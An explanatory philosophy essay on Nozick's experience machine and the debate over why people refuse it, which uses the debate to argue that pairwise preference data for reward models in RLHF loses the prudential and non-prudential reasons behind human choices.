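# Prudential and non-prudential reasons in human preference judgements for AI value learning

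## The experience machine and learning from pairwise judgements

A prudential reason for a choice concerns what is good for the person whose life is in question. Non-prudential reasons concern something else, such as a duty to other people, the beauty or admirableness of a life, or respect for truth. In the experience machine, a famous thought experiment, anyone may exchange real life for a simulation of whatever experiences they want. Most people decline, and philosophers have argued for half a century over which kind of reason moves them. The disagreement now also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train many AI systems on records of which of two options a person preferred, and these records do not include the person's reasons.

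### Nozick's two versions

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asks readers to suppose that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses her experiences in advance and can pick them from a large library that companies have compiled by researching the lives of others. Once inside, she does not know that she is in a tank and thinks everything is really happening. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life, though she programmes only two years at a time. After each two years, she spends ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank and picks her experiences for the next two.

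Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and changed several details. The choice is now whether to enter for the rest of one's life, without the compulsory breaks of the earlier version. "Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines. The person forgets having entered, so the knowledge that a machine made her pleasures cannot spoil them, and an optional random device can supply uncertainty if she wants some. Nozick asks whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

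Lorenzo Buscicchi, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, considers the time span the most relevant difference between Nozick's 1974 and 1989 versions. In the 1974 version, people leave the machine every two years. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put that version to students, 9% of those who refused gave an answer along the lines that getting out every two years would be depressing. This worry is sensible, but it is about unpleasant feelings, and Nozick wanted to find out whether anything besides feelings counts. The breaks are therefore a confound, a feature that affects people's answers although the question is not meant to measure it. The 1989 version removes this confound because it has no breaks.

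In both versions, Nozick tells readers to ignore certain considerations. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others, and readers should not ask who will service the machines if everyone does. They should also disregard the few moments of distress between deciding and entering, and assume that the machine works as described, since its technical feasibility has no bearing on the point. In the 1989 text, Nozick also sets aside the related questions of whether you could know that you are not already plugged in and whether the machine's experiences make up a real world of their own. He warns readers who already believe that only experiences matter not to base their answer on that belief, because the case is supposed to test it.

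Nozick thought that most readers would refuse to plug in, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has been in the tank for a long time isn't brave, kind or witty. The machine also limits us to a reality that people made. He then tried to meet these objections by imagining two more machines. A "transformation machine" would turn you into any sort of person you wished to be, and a "result machine" would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He expected readers to remain dissatisfied, and suggested that they want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

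In *What we learn from the experience machine*, Feldman (2011) wondered whether Nozick's passage works as a kind of Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it. Readers differ partly because Nozick asks, within a page, whether you *should* plug in, whether you *would*, and what else can *matter to us*. A person could answer each question differently, and none is explicitly about whether the machine would be good for you.

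### What is good for a person, and what else she may care about

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to attack hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. ("Well-being" and "welfare" both mean what is good for that person.) Hedonism is one of the mental state theories, which hold that only how a life feels from the inside affects well-being. Another mental state theory holds that a life goes better when the person *believes* she is getting what she wants, whether or not she is.

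Mental state theories allow that outside events can make a life go better or worse, but only through their effects on the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of winning a Nobel Prize, which on these theories benefits you only through its effects on your experience, such as the pleasure it causes. A perfect illusion of winning would therefore do you just as much good. So if the machine offers a lifetime of better experiences than reality does, a hedonist has to conclude that it is better *for you*. This looks awkward for hedonism, because 84% of the people in Weijers's test turned the machine down.

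How awkward a refusal to enter the experience machine is for hedonism about well-being depends on the reason for refusing. Hedonism about well-being is a theory only of a person's own good, so a hedonist may think that people ought to care about other things too. Someone could agree that life in the machine would be wonderful for her and still refuse to get in.

For example, a woman gives up a promising career to care for her young son. Years later, she says that this made her own life worse and that she would do it again. These claims are consistent because she was weighing more than her own good. She had prudential reasons to keep her job, since she loved the work and it gave her money and company, but she judged that what she owed her son mattered more. Her decision expresses an all-things-considered preference, meaning what a person would choose after weighing every reason, prudential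 or not.

Her neighbour also left a career when her own son was born, but she had come to dread the office and is far happier at home. She acted for a prudential reason. Someone who knows only that both women left their jobs can't tell that their reasons differed, and would be wrong to conclude from the first woman's choice that staying at home was good for her.

Non-prudential reasons need not be moral ones. A man may want to learn the truth about a dead friend, although he expects it only to hurt him, because he thinks the friendship deserves an honest view. Whether this reason is non-prudential is open to dispute, since on some theories of well-being knowing the truth is itself part of what is good for him. The same dispute applies to reasons for refusing the experience machine.

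### From comparisons to a score

A pairwise judgement is a person's answer when asked which of two options is better, or which she prefers. AI developers collect these judgements because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but people can usually say which of two answers they like more. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of a program's behaviour in Atari games and other tasks, and fitted a scoring function to their choices. With language models, a labeller sees a prompt and two replies and marks the one she prefers.

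The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a positive strength, and the chance that a person chooses A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as $e^{u}$, where $u$ is a score that may be any number, and then divide top and bottom by A's strength, we get

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u_A-u_B))}.$$

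When the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches one but never reaches it, which allows for occasional mistakes or changes of mind. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

Training means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each judgement the computer works out a loss, a penalty that is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made and large when it gave a low one:

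$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen over rejected}) = \ln\bigl(1+\exp(-(u_{\text{chosen}}-u_{\text{rejected}}))\bigr).$$

It then adjusts the scores so as to lower the average loss over the whole collection.

Suppose 100 people compare option A with option B, and 80 choose A. If the two scores start out equal, the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 0.69. If training then opens a gap of 3 in A's favour, the predicted share for A rises to 95%, but the average loss falls only to 0.65, because the model now gives a probability of just 5% to the choice that 20 people made. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is about 1.39 and the predicted share is exactly 80%. This gap can be calculated directly because it equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the share choosing A divided by the share choosing B, or $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx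 1.39$. Only the gap affects the loss, so the scores could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100.

Scores for two options can be worked out by hand, but developers also need scores for replies that nobody has compared. They therefore train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number. They train it on the recorded pairs using the loss above, and it can then score any text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure of the same name, or RLHF. The AI system writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring replies become more likely, which makes the score the system's objective. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, uses the same kind of record but adjusts the system on the pairs directly,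 without a separate reward model.

One can use the Bradley–Terry model without believing that people assign a number to every option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a convenient approximation and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. The gap of 1.39 could come from 100 people who each choose A four times in five, or from 80 who always choose A and 20 who always choose B, so it does not show how any particular person chooses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on whom the developers asked, what they asked them to label, and which loss they minimised.

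### How far current systems depend on comparisons

In 2022 this procedure was the main part of a language model's training after its initial training on web text. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Comparisons now play a smaller role. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, calls RLHF just one piece of a longer process. The part changing fastest is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics or programming. Several recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, also go through a stage in which one model learns from several specialised "teacher" models.

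Developers still use comparisons, though. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a model best known for its use of verifiable rewards, ends with a round of training that combines those rewards with reward models for general preferences. Training for Tülu 3, a fully open model, used about a million preference pairs. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preference judgements and rubrics (lists of criteria for a good reply) are the two dominant kinds of feedback where no one can check an answer mechanically. Whether a pleasant illusion is worse than a mixed reality is a question that no one can check this way.

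AI models now make many of the comparisons, and Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and machine judgements in the latest systems. Current AI systems therefore do not simply aggregate human judgements. But their training on matters of value very probably still relies partly on pairwise judgements.

### One choice, several possible reasons

Labellers seldom compare whole lives, but they do compare replies about how to live, and the mother's case is relevant there too. Suppose a user describes her job and her small son and asks what she should do. One reply advises her to stay in the job, the other to leave it, and the labeller prefers the second. He may think that she will be happier at home, or that she owes it to the child. He may find devotion beautiful. Or he may have grown up in a place where mothers stay at home and never thought about it.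 The recorded preference is the same in every case, and so is the resulting change in the reward model.

An example with invented figures shows how information is lost. Suppose that the gap of 1.39 is the lead of "leave the job" over "stay", and that the separate reasons add up to this total. The whole lead might come from welfare, or it might consist of −0.50 for welfare, +1.50 for duty and +0.39 for habit. An AI system that used the score as a guide to what is good for people would be right in the first case, but in the second it would recommend the option that is worse for the person who asked.

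Habit is a particular problem here because it can bias most people in the same direction. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random error, but more data does not remove a shared bias, which ends up in the score together with everything people care about. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preference is a "thin" notion, a bare ordering of two options that may stand for a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement. Without knowing why people prefer one option to another, we are unlikely to predict what they would endorse in a new situation. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values among the field's unproven presumptions. A well-designed set of comparisons may reveal more about people's reasons than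 a single comparison.

The choice between real life and the experience machine is a pairwise judgement, and philosophers have spent decades on what the answer is evidence of, a question that reward modelling leaves out. They have given three main interpretations of people's refusal to enter the machine. The first is that contact with reality is part of what is good for a person, so life in the machine would be worse for her however pleasant it felt. The second is that the refusal comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, in this case the life people already have. The third is that people refuse for moral or aesthetic reasons, because they think life in the machine is irresponsible or unadmirable, and may do so even if it would be the better life for them.

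## The view that refusals show what is good for people

On this view, people who refuse to enter the experience machine are right about what is good for them. Philosophers long treated the matter as settled. Buscicchi reports that Weijers once listed twenty-eight scholars who had written that the machine refutes hedonism and the other mental state theories, and the list was not complete. The view is attractive because someone who refuses gives up a lifetime of better experiences, and it is natural to think that she gets something good in return.

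### Why refusals do not settle the matter

Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, reconstructs Nozick's experience machine argument as a deductive one, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The first premise is that if only how a life feels affects well-being, most people will want to enter the machine. The second is that most people do not want to enter. The conclusion is that something besides how a life feels affects well-being.

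The conclusion follows, but the first premise is doubtful. It holds only if people see that the machine offers the best life for them and decide on that ground alone. Hawkins would refuse, even if someone assured her that the people she loves would be all right, because she would never learn what became of them. She is inclined to think that this knowledge is good for her, but she is fairly sure that she would want it even if it were not. She would therefore refuse whether or not mental state theories are true. To count only the refusals that people make out of self-interest, we would already need to know what is in a person's interest, which is what philosophers introduced the machine to find out.

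Another deductive argument starts from the premise that most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure. The conclusion is that reality is good for people in itself, so hedonism is false. Buscicchi objects that this infers what is valuable from what people value. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. A defender could add the premise that whatever most reasonable people value is good for everyone. The argument would then be valid, but the new premise is harder to believe than the conclusion.

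Desire theories of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, would also help to link refusals to what is good for people. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment assumes such a theory, so no result could support it or any other account of well-being. This is a good objection to treating a refusal as proof, but it has less force if a refusal is only evidence, because people's wants can indicate what is good for them without determining it.

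### The argument to the best explanation

Most defenders should therefore give up deduction and ask what would best explain the refusals, as a doctor asks which illness would best explain a set of symptoms. In a talk called *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out an argument of this kind, which comes from an earlier article by Weijers and Vanessa Schouten. Slightly shortened, it runs:

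1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to these people for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves.
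6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

The conclusion is only that it is reasonable to reject hedonism, so a few people who would happily enter the machine do not refute the argument, and neither does the fact that majorities are sometimes wrong. Weijers and Nicholls accept that people can care about the wrong things, but point out that ethics has to rely on intuitions about value at some stage. Hedonists rely on them too. They think pleasure is good for us largely because nearly everyone who feels it finds it worth having for its own sake. If that attitude is evidence that pleasure is good for us, hedonists have to explain why a similar attitude to reality is not evidence that reality is good for us too.

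However, the argument depends on two explanations, and both have competitors. People might refuse because they fear the machine or are attached to the life they have, in which case step 3 fails. Step 4 can fail even if reality does matter to people for its own sake. A man may care about the survival of a rainforest for its own sake, even if he will never visit it. The best explanation may be that the forest is valuable, but it would be odd to conclude that its survival is good *for him*. Reality might matter to people in the same way, so the argument needs a further reason to think that the value they see in it is prudential.

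### Comparing two lives that feel the same

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, tries to supply that reason with an argument directly about welfare, which does not depend on what anyone would choose or on what people value. He compares two people, A and B, whose lives feel exactly the same from beginning to end, although B spends his in an experience machine. Nobody cares about B or depends on him. Lin's premises are that A has higher welfare than B, and that A would not have higher welfare if hedonism were true. It follows that hedonism is false.

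Roger Crisp had earlier proposed comparing whole lives in this way, and Hawkins gives a detailed example. Molly and Polly are identical twins. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at 100. Scientists take Polly away minutes after her birth and connect her to a machine that gives her the same experiences as Molly, moment for moment. She also dies content at 100 and never learns the truth. Most people who hear the story are supposed to think that Molly had the better life, and to mean that it was better for her.

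Neither Polly nor the reader has to leave a real life behind in this story, so Lin holds that the comparison is not open to status quo bias. Hawkins notes that readers also have less reason to fear a breakdown, because both lives are over and the machine worked. Readers don't have to think that life in a machine is terrible either. Polly may have been much better off than someone who was poor, ill and alone in the real world, but if she was even slightly worse off than Molly, that still counts against a mental state theory.

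Some bias could remain, since readers live in the real world and may favour lives that resemble their own. Weijers and Nicholls seem to have this in mind when they suggest telling readers that both lives were very different from the readers' own. But preferring the familiar is different from being reluctant to give something up, and we would need separate evidence that this preference drives judgements about strangers.

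A hedonist may complain that the argument begs the question, because anyone who agrees that Molly was better off has already rejected hedonism. Lin replies that this alone can't be a fault, because the premises of any valid argument cannot all be true unless the conclusion is. The test is whether people have a reason to believe the premise before they accept the conclusion. They seem to have one, because someone who has never heard of hedonism can have a view about the twins.

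A hedonist could go further and try to explain the intuition away. In 2000, Matthew Silverstein argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desires for other things, and that intuitions against hedonism are therefore not evidence against it. Lin replies that this psychological claim would not support hedonism even if it were true. For example, if people have their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, it would not follow that reproduction is the only good thing, or that our belief in its goodness is more reliable than our other beliefs about value.

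Lin concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not rule it out. This seems right for an argument that rests on an intuition. Weijers and Nicholls spell out the argument's assumption that a widely shared intuition makes a belief reasonable unless there is good reason to think it mistaken. A hedonist can accept that the story of the twins counts against her theory but think that other arguments outweigh it. She can also argue that the intuition is mistaken, as some philosophers do. They say that readers favour the real life because it does some good in the world, which makes it morally better but not better for the person who lives it.

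An example by the philosopher Shelly Kagan makes the same comparison without a machine. Two businessmen die believing that they had everything they wanted: a loving wife, adoring children, a thriving firm and the respect of their community. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the firm would soon be bankrupt. He never found out, so his life felt just as good as the first man's.

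Kagan's example is easier to imagine than a lifetime in a tank, and fear of technology can't affect people's answers. If they still think that the deceived man had the worse life, the intuition about Polly is probably not just a dislike of machines. But the people around the deceived man treat him badly, and a reader who is angry on his behalf may go from thinking that they wronged him to thinking that his life went worse for him.

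### What follows for other theories of well-being

If Molly's life really was better for her, objective-list theories offer one explanation. On these theories, certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure, and some include contact with reality itself. *Lopsided Lives* (2017) says that the two lives in the equal-pleasure comparison have the same amount of hedonic goodness, but that the real one has much more of the other goods.

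This explanation doesn't require reality to have any value of its own. Polly's life might have been worse because she had no friends and climbed no mountains. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines a more sophisticated machine in which many people share one virtual world. They make choices and have relationships there, and climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro takes the same planning and skill as climbing the real one and carries the same risks. Crisp thinks many of the goods on the list would then be available, and he doubts that it matters to our well-being whether a world is real or virtual. If he is right, the twins give us a reason to reject hedonism but no reason to value reality as such. Comparing Molly with someone in a shared machine would better test whether reality has value of its own.

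Hawkins separates two other possibilities. Molly and Polly are twins who both want to visit Japan, but only Molly goes. Polly may be worse off because she doesn't get what she wants, or because she is wrong about what happened. We can't tell which from this case, since both are true of her. We could find out by comparing a woman whose wish comes true without her knowing with a woman who knows her wish has failed. The first is better off if only getting what one wants matters, and the second if only knowledge does.

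Desire theories seem to explain why life in the experience machine would be worse for most people. Most people want to write a novel or have friends, not just to feel as if they did, so the machine would leave their desires unsatisfied. But on these theories, reality is good only for people who want it. Buscicchi points to the minority who would like to plug in. A desire theory implies that they would be better off inside, which most people find hard to accept.

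Lowe and Stenberg argue in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also a serious problem for desire theories. One of their two objections closely follows the familiar one against hedonism. An objection of this kind might change Polly's desires. Suppose she only ever wanted her life to feel a certain way, and it did. She then got everything she wanted, so a desire theorist can no longer explain why her life went worse than Molly's.

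A desire theorist might accept this and say that such a person loses nothing. That is not absurd, and readers may well feel less sure about this Polly than about the original one. But anyone who says this must give up the claim that a life of illusion always lacks something, and a hedonist could then ask why the original Polly's case should trouble her so much. Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, raises a further problem by imagining a device that changes a person's desires until they match whatever is already the case. The user has no unsatisfied desires and sinks into apathy, and intuitively she is no better off. So a philosopher who rejects hedonism because of the experience machine has some reason to prefer an objective list theory to a desire theory, although a desire theorist can try to rule out desires that come from a machine.

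### The freebie problem

Weijers and Nicholls object that Lin's comparison, unlike Nozick's machine, lets a person choose reality without giving up pleasure. They call such an extra a freebie, and argue that it distorts people's judgement when they compare two lives that are otherwise the same. If A's and B's lives both score 7 out of 10 for experiences, but A's scores 9 for reality and B's scores 1, there is no reason to turn A's life down.

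They argue that no reasonable person is completely sure of her theory of well-being, so even a convinced hedonist should give some small chance to the view that reality is good for people. If she can have reality without giving anything up, she should choose it in case that view is true. Weijers and Nicholls give a parallel case that tests a desire theory. Two lives contain the same amount of satisfied desire, but one is happy throughout and the other is miserable. Even a staunch desire theorist should pick the happy one, and her choice would not show that she had given up her theory.

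A little arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Let $p$ be the probability that someone gives to the view that reality is good for people in itself, $v$ the amount of welfare it would add if so, and $d$ the welfare that comes from any extra pleasure in the machine. The expected advantage of the real life is then

$$p\,v-d.$$

When the two lives are equally pleasant, $d$ is zero, and the real life has the higher expected value for any $p$ above zero. If $v$ is 10, a hedonist with a $p$ of 0.05 expects the real life to be better by 0.5, and an opponent with a $p$ of 0.95 expects it to be better by 9.5, so both choose it. Their choices differ only when the machine offers more pleasure. If the extra pleasure is worth 2, the hedonist's figure falls to −1.5 and she plugs in, while her opponent's falls to 7.5 and he stays out.

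In *The freebie problem*, Weijers (2018) extends the objection to Kagan's businessmen. He also warns that philosophers who accept comparisons of this kind will end up as pluralists about every question of value, because each plausible candidate for a good will win its own comparison.

### Choosing a life and judging how good it was

Lin can reply that he never asked anyone to choose. The hedonist with a $p$ of 0.05 should choose Molly's life, but she should also say that Molly was probably not better off than Polly, because she thinks it 95% likely that the twins were equally well off. The freebie problem is about what it is rational to prefer, so it does not undermine a direct judgement of welfare.

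Weijers and Nicholls expect this reply. They say that choosing a life, preferring it and having the bare intuition that it is higher in value are "effectively equivalent" in most cases. They describe intuition as a fast, unconscious and probabilistic process that produces a good or bad feeling without indicating its cause. A reader might therefore feel drawn to Molly's life because it is the safe option, and report the feeling as a belief that Molly was better off.

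This could happen, but it is an empirical claim, and it may not explain the whole intuition. Imagine two women whose lives feel the same. Each hopes that a different distant star has an even number of planets. Only one of them is right, and neither ever finds out. On the simplest desire theory, the woman whose hope came true had the better life. Someone who gave that theory even a small chance of being true would have a reason to choose her life, but many people would probably deny that she was any better off. If so, people can distinguish a benefit from an extra that they would lose nothing by choosing, and Weijers was wrong to fear that every candidate for a good would be preferred in such comparisons.

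The freebie problem is worse when the question is badly worded. If people must name one of the twins, a hedonist who thinks they were probably equally well off cannot say so, and a slight doubt is enough to make her name Molly. Asking which life someone *should choose* brings back the uncertainty that Lin wanted to avoid. Rowland's 2017 survey has both faults, so it gives only weak support to Lin's premise, even though over 90% of people said that a stranger should choose the real one of two equally pleasant lives. It would be better to ask which twin was better off, allow the answer "neither", and ask people how sure they are, so that researchers could identify hedonists who name Molly only because of a slight doubt.

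Weijers and Nicholls would keep Lin's question about welfare but restore the trade-off between pleasure and reality. They propose telling people about a man whose whole life in a machine was very pleasant and a man whose real life was only slightly pleasant, then asking them to rate from 1 to 10 how good each life was for the man who lived it. If people rated the real life higher, a small doubt about hedonism would be unlikely to explain it. We would learn less from the opposite result, because reality might be good for people but still be worth less than so much pleasure.

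## The view that refusals show attachment to the present life

People who refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine stay in contact with reality, but they also keep the lives they already have. Some philosophers think people refuse mainly because they don't want to leave those lives, and would want to stay even if their lives turned out to be simulations. If these philosophers are right, refusals are weak evidence about whether contact with reality is good for people.

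### Reversing the starting point

In 1994, Adam Kolber reversed Nozick's question and asked whether you would get off an experience machine to which you were already connected. As Buscicchi explains, you would lose a good deal of pleasure by leaving for reality. The choice is still between a pleasant simulation and a less pleasant reality, but the simulation is now the life you would be giving up.

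The argument for a bias has four steps:

1. If people care only about how much pleasure and reality each life contains, they will choose the same life wherever they start.
2. Many people choose reality when they start in reality, but choose the machine when they start in the machine.
3. So the starting point affects their choice.
4. The starting point gives them no good reason to prefer a life, so its effect is a bias.

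Researchers have found the same pattern in much more ordinary choices. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

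Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, links such choices to people's tendency to value a possible gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Let $R$ be the value someone puts on contact with reality, and $P$ the value she puts on the machine's extra pleasure. If losses count double, she will enter the machine only if $P > 2R$, and leave it only if $R > 2P$. Suppose $R$ is 6 and $P$ is 9. By her own values the machine is better, but she won't enter it, because 9 is less than 12, though she would have stayed if she had started inside.

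Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect this bias in debates about human enhancement. Many people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Most of them would also think it bad to lower it. They then have to explain why the present level is better than levels slightly above and below it. Very few possible levels can be better than both their neighbours, so if they cannot explain this, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Sometimes people can justify keeping the status quo. For example, few doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain.

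The reversed experience machine is not quite a reversal test, although Weijers treats it as one. Bostrom and Ord's test keeps people's starting point fixed and asks about a change in the opposite direction. We can't ask that of someone who spends no time in a machine, because she can't spend less. It would also be no great coincidence if zero were the best amount of time, just as people who want no arsenic in water that has none are not showing a bias. Kolber's question changes the starting point, which makes it more like the electricity study. Bostrom and Ord also warn that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, and swapping one whole life for another is a very large change.

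### De Brigard's experiment

In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine question. He asked philosophy students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in such a machine and could now unplug and lead a different life in reality. He varied the description of that life, and about 24 students answered each version.

The share of students who chose to stay in the machine was 87% when the real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Students also split roughly in half in a neutral version that did not describe the life outside. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been experiencing, whether it is real or virtual.

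The often-cited figure of 13% who chose reality needs care because it comes from the prison version of the experiment. Buscicchi does not mention this when comparing it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine. Students given the prison version had a good reason to stay in the machine that had nothing to do with the status quo, since a person who values reality highly might still not value it enough to go to prison for it. Nozick had also told readers not to compare the machine with a terrible life. If anything, it is surprising that about three of the 24 students chose prison.

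The Monaco version is better evidence of attachment to the present life. The real life it offered was rich and glamorous, so students who valued either pleasure or reality had some reason to accept it, but half still refused. They may, however, have expected the machine to be more pleasant, since it can supply better experiences than money can buy, or doubted that they would enjoy being an artist in Monaco.

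Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, explains the gap between 87% and 50% without appealing to bias. He argues that many people think pleasure and reality are both good for them, but that pleasure matters more. Such people would reject a miserable real life but be much more willing to accept a pleasant one. This explains why more students would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison, but it explains less well why half preferred the machine to Monaco, unless they thought the machine was far more pleasant.

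Rowland also points out that if people favour the status quo, De Brigard's scenario biases them towards the machine. This is a good reason not to treat the 50% as an unbiased measure of how many people think life in a machine is best. It is a weaker objection to comparing the answers from the two starting points, because the bias is supposed to work in opposite directions in the two cases.

A rough calculation shows what the comparison could tell us. Let $v$ be the log-odds of choosing reality if neither life were the status quo, and let $s$ be the pull of the present life. In Nozick's version the pull favours reality, and in the reversed version it favours the machine:

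$$v+s=\ln\frac{P(\text{reality, starting in reality})}{P(\text{machine, starting in reality})},\qquad v-s=\ln\frac{P(\text{reality, starting in the machine})}{P(\text{machine, starting in the machine})}.$$

In Weijers's test of Nozick's version, 84% chose reality, so $v+s$ is about 1.66. In the Monaco case 50% did, so $v-s$ is zero. Both $v$ and $s$ are then about 0.83, which means that about 70% of people would choose reality if they had no present life to protect. If we use the prison figure instead, $v$ falls to −0.12 and the share to 47%. So people can be strongly attached to their present life and still clearly prefer reality, but the estimate of $v$ depends heavily on what they expect to find outside.

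Neither estimate is reliable, because De Brigard and Weijers asked different people and described the choice differently. De Brigard's groups were also very small. With 24 students, a result of 50% is compatible with a true share between about 31% and 69%. Buscicchi says the main flaws of De Brigard's experiments are the small sample and the lack of detail about how they were run. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to design a scenario in which neither life is the status quo.

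De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends the inverted scenario as evidence of bias, and discusses both status quo bias and risk aversion. A cautious person may stay where she is because she knows what her present life is like, even if she doesn't especially like it. Caution can be reasonable, but Nozick's readers are supposed to take the machine's quality for granted, so a refusal out of caution is not evidence that they value reality.

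De Brigard also points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. This suggests that people can value virtual lives, but its users know that their surroundings are virtual and meet other real people. Second Life is therefore more like Crisp's shared machine than Nozick's solitary tank. The title of De Brigard's chapter also implies more than an argument from bias can support. If bias explains the refusals, they are no longer evidence that reality matters, but it could still matter.

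### When staying put is not a bias

Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's work in 2011. The most important objection on his side of the debate is that people may rationally hold on to particular people and places, so preferring one's present life need not be a bias. A father would not exchange his daughter for a cleverer child who loved him more. He need not think she is the best child available, and he may know that he would have loved another child of his just as much. His choice depends on which child he already has, but it isn't a mistake.

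This objection is to the fourth step of the argument, which treats the effect of the starting point as a bias. Bostrom and Ord partly agree with it. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become fond of their gifts, and that this need not be irrational. They set such cases aside because they want to know whether a policy would have good consequences, which does not depend simply on what the person judging it likes. But someone deciding whether to enter an experience machine is deciding about her own life, and her attachments may well be relevant to what is good for her.

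Smith also objected that the students were not representative of people in general, and that they were answering a questionnaire rather than facing a real decision. Buscicchi replies that the experiments aim to test how philosophers have used intuitions, not to find out what people in general think, and that people who don't face a real choice may judge more rationally. The first reply is fair if De Brigard only wants to cast doubt on the philosophers' argument. The second is less convincing, because people answering a questionnaire don't have to leave anyone behind. If attachment is a good reason to stay, their calm may lead them to give it too little weight.

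Weijers's own reversed scenario, the Trip to Reality, shows how hard it is to separate attachment from bias. At a conference, you learn that you have been living in an experience machine. You take a pill that brings you to reality, which is similar but a little duller. Most of your friends and family are also in machines or do not exist, and your real father is not the man you knew. You can stay, or take another pill that returns you to your old life and erases your memory of reality. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's version. But the scenario changes more than the starting point, because you would now find your family in the machine.

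Weijers does not think every attachment is a bias. His example is a child's first pair of shoes, which have almost no monetary value but bring back happy memories for the parents. On his view, keeping them would be irrational only if the parents preferred them to something that would give them more joy, other things being equal. This test works if joy is all that matters. But a mother may want to keep the shoes because her son learned to walk in them, and it is not obvious that she should swap them for an identical pair that would make her slightly happier. Calling her irrational for refusing assumes something close to hedonism, which is the view in dispute.

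A better test would vary what people stand to lose. In one version of the reversed scenario, the people someone loves could come with her to reality, and in another they could not. If she stays because of them, she should be much more willing to leave when they can come too. If she favours whatever she has now, bringing them along should make little difference. Researchers could vary familiar places and unfinished projects in the same way. They could also ask about someone who has just arrived in a life and has not yet formed ties there, since a strong preference for that life would look more like a bias than attachment.

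It would also help to tell people how much the starting point affects answers like theirs, and then ask whether they stand by their choice. An electricity customer may well change her mind when she learns that she would have chosen the other service if she had started with it, but the father would not give up his daughter on learning that he would have loved another child. Standing by a choice is some evidence that people are acting on something they care about, though it does not prove that the choice is rational, since people can cling to their mistakes.

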